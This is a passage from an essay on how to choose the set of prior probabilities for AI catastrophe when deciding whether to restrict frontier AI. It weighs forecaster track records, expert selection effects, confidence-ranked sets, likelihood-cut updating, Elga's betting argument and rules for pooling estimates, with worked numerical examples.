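| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
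| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But the superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. The superforecasters were also less wrong about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. A tendency to expect less change could explain both results, since it would have helped the superforecasters where technology stalled and hurt them where it advanced quickly. If so, their score depends heavily on the mix of questions.

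The most important result for choosing priors is that the more accurate forecasters were neither consistently more worried nor consistently less worried about long-run risk than the others. The institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their views on the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant.

Weights based on these scores would therefore barely change the average. With equal weights, the average of the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% is 1.69%. A 60–40 split, which is generous for such a small difference in accuracy, gives 1.4% if it favours the superforecasters and 2.0% if it favours the experts. The range between the two medians changes only if a cut-off excludes one group, and any cut-off that did so would treat a statistically insignificant difference as decisive.

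Applying the cut-off to individuals wouldn't help much either. If accuracy is unrelated to risk estimates, keeping the most accurate quarter is like keeping a random quarter. The hull would probably shrink because a smaller sample has fewer outliers, not because the people kept know more about AI danger.

An analyst might object that only the AI questions are relevant. The same improvement in language models probably caused all four AI results. If they amount to a single observation, it is about 2.5 times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. Weighting the two groups in proportion to those probabilities gives the experts 72% of the weight and an average of about 2.3%. If the four results were independent, the ratio would be about 65 and the experts would get 98% of the weight.

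Even this modest advantage concerns the speed of AI progress, which is only part of the disagreement about danger. When some of the participants later assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The ratio of the two groups' odds fell only from about nine to about six, so most of the gap remained when both groups made the same assumption about timing. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants also agreed considerably more about near-term AI developments than about AI risk, so near-term questions are a weak way to distinguish between participants.

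### Later results

The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to find that its forecasters underestimate AI. In late 2025, the median expert on its LEAP panel expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute plans to identify the forecasters who did best on such questions and see what they believe about other topics, which is the comparison a competence rule needs.

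Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts less so, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated its speed. If competence were judged by accuracy about AI progress, company leaders would do well, but a government would still have reason to be wary of letting them set the bounds on a decision about restricting their own products.

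In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of major risks, superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% to an AI-driven disaster by 2050 that is far smaller than extinction, while experts gave 62%. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction therefore don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

Forecasters also change their minds. When the panel first compared AI with other technologies, superforecasters most often expected it to be "technology of the decade". By the eighth survey, their most common answer was "the technology of the century", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A forecaster's track record is therefore weak support for an estimate they made in 2022 and may since have abandoned. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick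 Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and the experts 9%.

### Who counts as an expert?

Without a useful track record, the case for giving one group's estimates more weight rests on credentials, which differ by group. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but predicting how societies will use them or whether people will keep control of them is a different skill. Safety researchers have spent the most time studying AI danger. Superforecasters have demonstrated skill at forecasting, and most have no career stake in the answer.

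Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* defends relying on superforecasters, arguing that when incentives for accuracy are impossible, we eventually have to trust that reasonable people with good records can give honest and intelligent answers. But *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that superforecasters are a tiny minority of the people who volunteered for tournaments, and that tournament questions are much more clearly defined than real problems. Skill at predicting an election with a fixed date may not carry over to predicting an unprecedented event.

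The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. Anyone who includes superforecasters' estimates solely because of their scores would have to include AI systems' estimates too, although language models' answers about extinction may just repeat the published surveys.

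People's existing beliefs also affect which of these groups they join. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, half of whom put the danger at 1% and half at 10%. A fifth of the more worried half go into safety work, but only one in 25 of the less worried half do. The safety group then has 100 people at 10% and 20 at 1%, so its median is 10%. Of the other 880 researchers, 480 are at 1%, so their median is 1%. Surveys of the two groups would appear to show that studying safety multiplies the estimate by ten, even though nobody has changed their mind.

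Suppose that half of the remaining researchers who would answer 1% don't respond because they think the question is too silly to answer with a number. The other 240 respond, alongside 400 colleagues who answer 10%, so the second group's median also becomes 10%. The two surveys now agree only because of who answered.

Selection can also lower estimates among people who build AI, because those who think advanced AI is likely to be disastrous may avoid the career. Those who stay have a financial reason to think the work is safe. Some safety researchers presumably became worried by studying the subject, in which case their concern reflects knowledge. A single survey can't separate these explanations. But among machine-learning researchers, thinking about the subject doesn't seem to raise estimates much, since those who had thought about it a lot gave AI Impacts similar or only slightly higher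 figures.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives the concerned group's forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% and the sceptical group's as 0.12%. All of the concerned participants were experts in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. One reader of Astral Codex Ten attributed the gap mostly to selection, which must be at least partly right, since the organisers were looking for a gap. The figures show how far apart informed people can be, but not how far apart experts and superforecasters typically are.

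Selection distorts medians and weights more than it distorts a hull. In the invented field, the hull of the individual answers runs from 1% to 10% in every survey, as long as at least one person from each side responds. A hull is at risk when the entry rule admits only one group. Every prior in a set limited to the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 would favour the restriction, so the choice of whom to call an expert would determine the verdict.

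### Excluding the uninformed

Someone who accepts all this can still defend a weaker rule that uses expertise only to exclude uninformed people, not to rank informed ones. The tournament provides good evidence for excluding the uninformed. The Forecasting Research Institute also put the short-run questions to educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd, and ten times the largest gap between the tournament's own groups.

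A set of priors can use such a rule, because it only requires deciding which sources to admit. The public's answers about extinction also changed about a millionfold with the format of the question, so it is doubtful that they express stable opinions. An analyst therefore has good reason to leave them out, even if she has no reason to prefer a superforecaster to a machine-learning researcher.

But the rule removes few of the estimates that cause the problem. It might exclude Andreessen's 0%, since he is an investor who didn't define the event. It could hardly exclude LeCun, who has spent his career in AI research, and three of the other illustrative values are medians of groups the rule is meant to admit. Yudkowsky is a harder case, because he has no conventional academic credentials but has written about this danger for longer than most of the people who would judge him. Keeping his estimate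 leaves the hull at 0.01% to 95%, and removing it narrows the hull to 0.01% to 25%, which still leaves the decision unsettled.

The rule also doesn't exclude estimates of zero. The seven tournament participants who answered exactly zero all belong to groups that outscored the public. No evidence could ever change such an estimate, but ignorance doesn't explain that flaw, so an analyst who wants to exclude zero has to object to the number itself.

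## Letting evidence and stakes decide which priors count

An analyst can also decide whether a prior belongs in the set based on how well the evidence supports it and how much is at stake in the decision. On this view, a prior of 3% has the same standing whether it comes from a famous scientist, an anonymous forum post or nobody at all.

### Ranking priors by reliability

*Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin, 1982) describes an early version. The decision-maker ranks probability distributions by how well her information supports each one (their "epistemic reliability"). She discards those below a chosen level, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the remaining distributions is highest. Decision theorists call this last step maximin expected utility.

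Suppose an analyst has a detailed model of how AI safeguards fail, which supports any prior from 2% to 5%, and a loose analogy with past technologies, which supports 0.3%. If she accepts only evidence as reliable as the detailed model, her set is 2–5%, and the restriction on frontier AI is the better choice under every prior in it. If she accepts the analogy too, the lower bound falls to 0.3% and the unanimity rule no longer gives an answer. The number of people who have published 0.3% doesn't matter unless they know something she doesn't.

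### Higher stakes, larger sets

In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) lets the stakes determine how much confidence a probability judgment needs before anyone relies on it. He imagines a regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The experts disagree somewhat, but a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 seems to represent their views, and he approves the factory. The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. Pollen is as likely to reach the neighbouring fields as the fumes were, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger.

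Multiplying every outcome by a thousand doesn't change which option has the higher expected value, so the maize would also pass a standard analysis. The governor hesitates because he isn't confident enough in the 1 in 100,000 figure to rely on it when so much could go wrong. Hill thinks this is reasonable. The governor's beliefs are the same in both cases, but he demands more confidence in the second.

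Hill represents this with a confidence ranking, a series of sets of priors in which each set contains the one before. The smallest set supports precise judgments held with little confidence, and the larger sets support vaguer judgments held with more. A function that he calls the cautiousness coefficient assigns one of the sets to each level of stakes. (Demanding more confidence enlarges Hill's set, whereas demanding more reliability from each distribution shrinks Gärdenfors and Sahlin's. A cautious person would therefore set a *low* bar for reliability, to let more distributions in.)

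He illustrates the effect with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that between 1 and 10,000 are red, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are. One bet pays $10 million if he draws a blue ball and costs him $1 billion if he draws a red one. With so much to lose, he uses the 1% limit he is certain of, which gives a worst expected value of −$100,000, and he refuses. A second bet pays $10,000 on blue and costs $1 million on red. At these lower stakes he is willing to rely on his advisers' estimate, which gives a worst expected value of $9,989.90, and he accepts. Under the 1% limit, the second bet's worst expected value would be −$100, and he would have to refuse it too.

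The same reasoning has an awkward consequence for AI. Suppose an analyst has the following nested sets for the probability of catastrophe.

| Confidence required | Set | Output of the unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2–5% | Act |
| Medium | 0.5–10% | Undecided |
| High | 0.05–50% | Undecided |

A charity is considering a study of how to prepare for AI danger. Funding the study would waste $1,000 if there is no danger, and skipping it would lose $99,000 if there is. The ratio of these losses is the same as for the restriction on frontier AI, so the action threshold is again 1%. The charity has little at stake, so it can use the smallest set and fund the study, but a government deciding on the restriction has to use the largest set and gets no verdict. Under the unanimity rule, an analysis is least likely to settle the decisions with the most at stake.

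Hill's model avoids this because its final step is maximin instead of unanimity. With the largest set, the highest expected loss from acting is just under 1 and the highest expected loss from refraining is 49.5, so the government adopts the restriction. But as with Levi's worst-case tie-breaker, almost any set with probabilities on both sides of the threshold leads to the same choice. Higher stakes therefore push the decision towards the restriction whatever the evidence is.

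That bias comes partly from the cost table's assumption that the restriction works and has no disastrous side effects. Hill measures the stakes of each option by its own worst consequence. If enforcing the restriction could start a war, its worst case would also be grave, and it would no longer automatically be the maximin choice.

### Reporting sets at several levels of confidence

*Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, applies the model to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel gives many of its findings one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high, depending on how much evidence there is and how well the sources agree. It often attaches a confidence level to a probability. In its fifth assessment, for example, the panel had medium confidence that climate sensitivity is "very unlikely" to exceed 6°C, which means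 a probability of at most 10%.

Each confidence level can correspond to one of Hill's nested sets. In an illustration consistent with the IPCC's findings, the probability that climate sensitivity exceeds 6°C is 0–10% at medium confidence and 0–20% at high confidence. Bradley and colleagues found no case in which the IPCC had answered the same question at two confidence levels. They recommend that it do so where the evidence allows, because choosing a single level means choosing how cautious the reader should be. Policymakers would instead judge the stakes and decide how cautious to be, using sets supplied by scientists.

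An expert panel on AI could publish the three rows of the table above in the same way and leave a minister to choose between them. The panel would fix all three sets before anyone considered the stakes, which protects the approach from the charge that people would believe whatever suited the decision. The approach also doesn't require the panel to include every published figure. Bradley and colleagues say that when the probabilities come from other people's opinions, the decision-maker need only consider those in which she has some confidence.

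The hard part is making sure everyone means the same thing by "high confidence". Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that this would need a common scale, which climate science lacks. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of a later version of the proposal, argues that the IPCC could not implement it coherently and that an attempt might mislead readers. *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, the reply by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), describes their aim as incrementally tidying the panel's existing language. A common scale would be harder to agree on for AI, where researchers disagree even about what kind of evidence is relevant.

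### Dropping the priors that predicted worst

The nested sets depend on someone's judgment of confidence. Another proposal uses observations to decide which priors count. Under the standard rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the analyst updates and keeps every prior that gave the evidence a probability above zero, and discards the rest. A prior that gave the evidence a probability of one in a billion therefore stays and can still set a bound.

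Cattaneo, in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, objects that this makes the usual rules discontinuous, so that a tiny change in the model can cause a large jump in the result. He proposes the α-cut instead. The analyst finds the prior that gave the observed evidence the highest probability, drops any prior that gave it less than α times that probability, and updates the rest by Bayes' theorem. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider use a similar test in their work on learning under ambiguity. The philosopher Seamus Bradley (not the Bradley of the climate proposal) defends a rule of this kind in *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* because it lets people with very wide sets of priors learn from evidence.

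Suppose that a worrying result in a safety test has a probability of 0.5 if AI is dangerous and 0.1 if it is not. An analyst whose prior for danger is *p* would have expected it with probability

0.5*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*).

The probability of the result is about 0.10 under a prior of 0.01% and 0.48 under a prior of 95%, a ratio of 0.21. Both priors stay in the set because this ratio is above the α of 0.15.

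Suppose a second test gives the same result, and the two tests are independent given the truth about the danger. The probability of both results is 0.25*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*), which has the following values for the five illustrative priors.

| Prior | Probability of both results | As a fraction of the best | Posterior under ordinary updating | With α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0100 | 0.04 | 0.25% | Dropped |
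| 0.38% | 0.0109 | 0.05 | 8.7% | Dropped |
| 3% | 0.0172 | 0.07 | 43.6% | Dropped |
| 25% | 0.0700 | 0.29 | 89.3% | Kept |
| 95% | 0.2380 | 1 | 99.8% | Kept |

Ordinary updating keeps all five priors, and the posteriors run from 0.25% to 99.8%, so the decision on frontier AI remains unsettled. After the cut, only the two highest priors remain, and both favour the restriction. This settles the decision only because the cut removes the 0.01% prior, whose posterior of 0.25% is below the 1% threshold. Removing the 0.38% and 3% priors makes no difference, because their posteriors are above the threshold.

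The most extreme estimate determines how severe the cut is. If nobody had published 95%, the best prior would be 25%, and 0.38% and 3% would both have survived. The 0.01% estimate would still have been cut, but only narrowly, with a ratio of 0.143. A single alarming estimate can therefore eliminate moderate ones. This differs from the influence it has over a hull, but isn't obviously better.

Reassuring evidence rules out priors more slowly in this example. A clean test has a probability of 0.5 if AI is dangerous and 0.9 if it is not, so ruling out the 95% prior takes four clean results in a row.

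### Choosing the best prior, or keeping those that data cannot separate

As α rises towards 1, the cut leaves only the prior under which the evidence was most probable. Statisticians call this the type-II maximum likelihood prior, and Berger and Berliner studied how to select it from a contamination class and use it for the rest of the analysis. In the class that runs from 2.7% to 12.7% around a base of 3%, this rule selects the upper bound after one worrying test result and the lower bound after one clean result, however weak the evidence, because the probability of the result rises or falls steadily with *p*. Applied to all five illustrative values, the rule would select 95% after a single worrying test.

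Berger and Berliner connect the method with empirical Bayes, in which analysts estimate a prior from many similar cases. An insurer with records of thousands of drivers can learn how accident rates vary between them and use that as the prior for a new customer. There is only one case of AI catastrophe to predict, so analysts can learn very little from the data about which prior is right.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a more forgiving test to decide how far a set of models should extend around a central one. They calculate how often someone with a given amount of data would pick the wrong model of two by choosing the one that fits better. If these detection errors are common, there is not yet enough data to distinguish the models, and both belong in the set.

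If the priors of 0.01% and 95% are equally likely to be right, an analyst who picks the one that better fits a single test result would be wrong 31% of the time. With two tests, the error rate would be 23%. If she keeps any pair of priors with an error rate above 10%, she would need nine tests to separate these two. The α-cut drops the low prior after two bad results because it uses only the results that occurred. The detection-error calculation uses all the results that could have occurred, including the mixed ones that would have misled her.

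### Hot climate models and machine learning

Climate scientists faced this problem when several of their newest models produced a climate sensitivity above 5°C. Some of these "hot" models also simulated more warming over recent decades than thermometers had recorded. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC used observed warming and other evidence to constrain its projections of future temperatures, rather than weighting every model equally. The panel's best estimate of sensitivity was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C at high confidence, according to Hill's slides *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (2025).

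This is a good precedent for judging numbers instead of their sources, since the laboratories behind the hot models were as reputable as the others. But the panel still left a probability of up to 10% for sensitivities above 5°C, because it judged lower values "very likely", and it had only medium confidence in that judgment. That is closer to moving a value into one of Hill's outer sets than to dropping it. The comparison also worked because past warming is a smaller amount of what the models predict, whereas there is no partial extinction to compare with forecasts of a complete one.

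Machine-learning researchers have recently adopted likelihood cut-offs to express how unsure a system is about its predictions. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting a model as plausible if its likelihood, divided by that of the best-fitting model, exceeds a threshold. The credal set contains the predictions of all the plausible models. A lower threshold makes the set more likely to be correct but less precise. The paper approximates the set by training a group of models, which often takes too much computation for the largest systems. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) develops an approximation that takes less computation. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) uses such sets in experiments with image classifiers.

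*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes that these sets are nested, as Hill's are. They include every possible distribution when α is close to zero and shrink as α rises, until only the best-fitting prediction remains when α is 1. Researchers can test a threshold for image classifiers by checking the predictions against images with known labels, but nobody can do this for a threshold that excludes estimates of AI catastrophe.

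### Does the cut count evidence twice?

The α-cut uses each test result twice, first to discard priors and then to update the ones that remain. A defender has a good reply to critics who call this double counting, because in Bayes' theorem reweighting a set of priors and updating each of them are two parts of a single calculation. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to priors of 0.01% and 95%. After two bad results, the weight on the first falls to about 4%, and both priors are updated. The weighted average of the two posteriors is 95.8%, exactly what she would get by averaging the priors first and updating once.

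The reply depends on giving the priors equal weight at the start. An analyst who initially considered the low prior a thousand times more credible than the high one should still consider it about 42 times more credible after both tests. The α-cut drops the low prior anyway, because it doesn't take initial credibility into account.

This can go badly wrong in medicine. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a patient has two positive results from tests as weak as the ones in this example, the probability that she is ill is 0.25%. A doctor who threw out the prior of 0.01% because the results were more likely under a prior of 95% would ignore how rare the disease is. The doctor has statistics to support her prior, and nobody has comparable statistics for AI catastrophe. The cut is therefore less absurd for AI, but equal weights still don't follow from the lack of statistics.

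The reply does not cover another kind of double counting. A published estimate usually reflects the evidence its author had seen. If a forecaster lowered her estimate after a clean safety test, an analyst should not use the same test to decide whether to keep that estimate. Millner, Dietz and Heal had the same worry about choosing the best study of climate sensitivity. The cut is therefore better justified for the 2022 tournament medians, which predate several years of new evidence, than for estimates published last month.

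### Is the choice of α arbitrary?

No theorem fixes α, but it can be related to ordinary confidence levels. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* points out that −2 times the logarithm of the relative likelihood is the usual likelihood-ratio statistic. For one continuous quantity and plenty of data, an α of about 0.15 gives roughly a 95% confidence interval. When the data are one or two tests of a yes-or-no hypothesis, this match is only a guide, but it still gives people a familiar scale for comparing thresholds.

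| α | Approximate confidence level | Bad results needed to drop the 0.01% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 90% | 1 |
| 0.15 | 95% | 2 |
| 0.036 | 99% | 3 |

Hill suggests that people might use 90% intervals when little is at stake and insist on 99% when the stakes are high. An analyst following this advice would use the last row for the restriction on frontier AI. But after three bad results, ordinary updating has already raised the 0.01% prior to 1.2%, which is above the action threshold, so all five illustrative priors support the restriction without any cut. At the level of caution suited to this decision, the α-cut doesn't produce the verdict any sooner, and even at 0.15 it does so only one test earlier.

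This supports Seamus Bradley's argument in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) against relying too heavily on such rules. People often adopt them to escape "belief inertia", in which a set never responds to evidence, but Bradley argues that many credal sets do not have this problem. None of the five illustrative values is inert. The cut would help more with an estimate of exactly zero, which ordinary updating can never move.

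### The cost in coherence

*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) tested the α-cut with simulated players who bet on coins of unknown bias. In each of 1,000 rounds, the players saw four more tosses and then bet on heads, bet on tails or declined to bet. Players who used the cut, with α at 0.75, earned no more than players who kept all their priors, although the cut is supposed to make people learn faster. A player with one flat prior did at least as well as either overall.

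They also show that the cut can lead to strong conclusions from almost no data. With α above about 0.505, a single heads is enough to drop the hypothesis that the coin is fair. A low α only delays this. At 0.15, three heads in a row would rule out a fair coin if the set also includes a prior that is certain of heads. But when a coin always lands heads, a player who starts with every possible prior and uses an α of 0.75 moves to an interval of 75–100% after the first toss and stays there for the next 199.

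In another of their examples, the player is guaranteed a loss. She cuts the set separately for each bet, which raises the lowest acceptable probability of heads when she considers betting on heads, and the lowest acceptable probability of tails when she considers betting on tails. She pays 0.6 for each bet, 1.2 in total, although only one can win and the prize is 1. An analyst who makes one cut and uses the same set for every option avoids this loss, but she may still abandon her own plans. Before the two safety tests, all five priors are in her set, and the best response to two bad results depends on which prior she uses. Once those results arrive, the cut removes the 0.01% prior and she adopts the restriction.

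Seamus Bradley has suggested keeping α low, accepting some incoherence in return for faster learning, or judging a series of choices as a whole instead of one at a time. Peden and colleagues reply that the last of these requires people to remember their earlier choices. The objection is fair for individuals but weak for governments, which keep records. Gong and Meng (2017) warn more generally in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that analysts must use their own judgment to choose among updating rules for sets, and that these rules often lead to incompatible conclusions.

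### How little the evidence separates the estimates

A likelihood cut-off can drop an estimate only if the people in the dispute expected different things to have happened by now, and most published estimates concern an outcome decades away. Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 95% and spreads the risk evenly over the years from 2026. Each year without extinction counts against her estimate, but with α at 0.15 it would stay in the set until about 2073. A forecast with a short deadline could also stay in the set after the deadline passes. Williams's 70% for extinction within three years gives a 30% chance of survival, which is above α, so three uneventful years without regulation would not remove it. Survival is also the only result anyone could record, so this kind of evidence can never count against the low estimates.

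Safety tests provide evidence sooner, but people disagree about what the results mean. The worked example assumed that everyone gives a bad result a probability of 0.5 if AI is dangerous and 0.1 if it is not. Suppose a sceptic with a prior of 0.01% thinks harmless systems often behave badly in artificial tests, and puts the probability at 0.5 in both cases. He then gives two bad results a probability of 0.25, slightly higher than the 0.238 that the forecaster at 95% gives them. The cut would keep his prior, and updating would leave it at 0.01%. Epstein and Schneider's version allows for such disagreement by testing each prior together with its own account of the evidence.

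An analyst could instead impose one likelihood ratio on everybody, and the cut would then remove the sceptic's prior after two bad results. But the removal would depend on her own view of what the tests mean, which the sceptic disputes. To settle that dispute with evidence, researchers would need tests for which the two sides had stated different predictions in advance.

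## The case against using a set at all

Every rule for building a set can leave the restriction on frontier AI undecided, and some critics take that as a reason to give up sets. Some argue that a rational analyst should hold a single probability, however thin her evidence. Others think the published estimates contain too little information to support even a set.

### Elga's two bets

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives the best-known argument for a single probability. In its example, someone who has little idea whether it will rain tomorrow learns that a bookmaker will offer her two bets, one right after the other. With bet A, she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. With bet B, she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational person who cares only about money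 would turn down both.

Nobody with a single probability *p* for rain would decline both bets. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*p* dollars, which is positive if *p* is below 60%, and Bet B has an expected value of 25*p* − 10, which is positive if *p* is above 40%, so at least one bet is always worth taking. Now suppose the bettor has a set of probabilities from 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A then runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10, so the unanimity rule gives no verdict on either. If she takes that as permission to decline, she may turn down both and give up a certain $5.

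A government could make the same mistake. Suppose its set runs from 0.5% to 5%. Compared with doing nothing, the restriction on frontier AI gains 99 if there is danger and loses 1 if there is none. Scrapping an older safeguard loses 98 if there is danger and gains 1.5 if there is none, and the effects of the two measures add up. The restriction breaks even at a probability of 1% and scrapping the safeguard at about 1.5%. Both figures fall inside the set, so it doesn't settle whether to adopt either measure. A government that does nothing in such cases would reject both, although adopting both would leave it better off by 1 if there is danger and by 0.5 if there is none.

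Elga considers several rules that would stop the bettor from declining both bets. One is to bet as if her probability were the midpoint of her interval, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to her, and Elga finds it odd that evidence too vague to determine an exact probability should determine an exact price. The midpoint also depends on the scale. For a set from 0.1% to 5%, it is 2.55% on the probability scale but about 0.7% on the log-odds scale, and these two values fall on opposite sides of the action threshold.

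Under another rule, she drops the priors that favoured Bet A once she has declined it. Her set narrows to 60–80%, so she accepts Bet B. Elga objects that she would be changing her opinion about the weather because of her own choice, which is no evidence about rain. She could instead plan to accept Bet B after declining Bet A, or regard declining both as an irrational sequence of individually reasonable choices. Elga replies that Bet B offers the same money to someone who has just declined Bet A as to someone who never heard of Bet A. If she cares only about money, her earlier choice shouldn't affect what she may do now.

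That last reply is weaker for a government, which can put both measures into one bill. Adopting both is better than doing nothing under every prior in the set, so the government can rule out doing nothing, even though the unanimity rule doesn't determine which of the four possible combinations is best.

### Replies from defenders of sets

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that one decision rule escapes the argument: maximin expected utility, which picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the numbers. If the bettor has taken Bet A, taking Bet B as well guarantees her $5, while declining it leaves her with a lowest expected value of −$5. If she has declined Bet A, taking Bet B has a lowest expected value of −$7.50, so she would decline that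 too. Because she can foresee this, her choice about Bet A is between $5 and nothing, and she takes both bets.

Elga points out that maximin has its own drawbacks, such as sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information. It is also biased towards restricting frontier AI, as is Hill's model. Mahtani has a more general objection. The bettor has to predict what she will do about Bet B, but Mahtani argues that people with imprecise probabilities can't make that prediction because they bet in unstable ways. Mahtani thinks defenders of sets may still have an answer, though one with significant drawbacks.

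Other defenders deny that declining both bets is irrational. Levi holds that when several priors are permissible, a person may use one for the first bet and another for the second. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. *Credal Dilemmas* (Moss, 2014) even treats such sequences of choices as evidence for imprecise probabilities, because our intuitions about them are more complicated than Elga allows.

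Bradley's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that bad choices don't necessarily show a problem with the beliefs behind them. People who can't rank two careers may also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off, but that doesn't mean one career must be better. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, favors sets for a reason unrelated to betting. He thinks the proper response to incomplete evidence is to refrain from assigning precise probabilities. If he is right, an analyst who settles on 2.3% for AI catastrophe misrepresents her evidence, even if she bets well.

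Single probabilities have one clear practical advantage in forecasting tournaments, because organisers can score them with a strictly proper rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster expects the best score only if she reports her real opinion. Bradley's article cites a proof that no numerical scoring rule for sets is strictly proper, so a tournament can't reward honest intervals in the same way.

Even if Elga's argument succeeds, it doesn't resolve the disagreement over AI. He requires each perfectly rational person to have one probability, but he leaves open whether two people with the same evidence may have different ones. LeCun at 0.01% and Yudkowsky at 95% could both meet that requirement. A minister persuaded by Elga would still need her own probability, and she might try to get it by pooling theirs.

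### Pooling the estimates

The simplest pool is the average of the *n* probabilities:

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ *n*.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/*n*), and P = O ÷ (1 + O).

Both formulas can weight some forecasters more than others, for example by past performance, but equal weights are enough to show the difficulty. The five illustrative values average 24.7%. Their odds multiply to about 0.000000075, and the fifth root of that gives odds of about 0.038, or a probability of 3.6%. Both results are above 1% and favour the restriction.

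If a sixth person publishes an estimate of one in a hundred million, the average falls to 20.6%, but the geometric result falls to 0.30%, which favours refraining. The table also shows the effects of other changes to the list.

| Estimates in the pool | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| The five illustrative values | 24.7% | 3.6% |
| With one in a hundred million added | 20.6% | 0.30% |
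| With Thorstad's 0.00002% added instead | 20.6% | 0.49% |
| With Yampolskiy's 99.999999% added instead | 37.2% | 58% |
| With Yudkowsky's 95% removed | 7.1% | 0.79% |

One more forecaster can reduce the arithmetic mean by at most a sixth, and it would take another 119 forecasters, all answering zero, to bring it below 1%. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so a sixth estimate below about one in 70,000 would reverse the conclusion. A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are.

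An analyst might prefer the geometric mean because, unlike the average, it gives the same result whether she pools or updates first. She might prefer the average because a single sceptic can't pull it close to zero. Either way, she has to decide whether Thorstad and Yampolskiy belong on the list, just as she would with a set. Pooling also makes the effect of that decision harder to see. A hull from 0.00002% to 95% shows that somebody is very sceptical, whereas a pooled figure of 0.49% looks like moderate agreement that the danger is small.

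Pooling can also override a unanimous group if its members disagree about costs as well as probabilities. Two ministers might both put the cost of a false alarm at 1. One gives the danger a probability of 0.05% and puts the cost of missing it at 999. The other gives it 5% and puts the cost at 9. Both would refrain from a restriction, because their expected costs of refraining are about 0.50 and 0.45, compared with almost 1 for acting. But averaging their probabilities and their costs gives 2.525% and 504. The expected cost of refraining is then 12.7, so a decision based on the averages would impose the restriction that both ministers reject. Bradley's article reports a 1989 theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish that when members of a group differ in both respects, no compromise pair of probabilities and values is guaranteed to respect every preference they share. The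 problem doesn't arise when everyone accepts the same costs, because any average of the probabilities lies between the lowest and the highest.

### A distribution over priors

Some Bayesians would keep every estimate and treat the question of which is right as one more uncertain quantity. In this hierarchical approach, the analyst gives each candidate prior a weight that reflects how credible she finds it. Her prior for the catastrophe is then the weighted average,

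P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. If only this average enters the decision, the analyst is back to using a single probability. With equal weights on the five illustrative values, it is again 24.7%.

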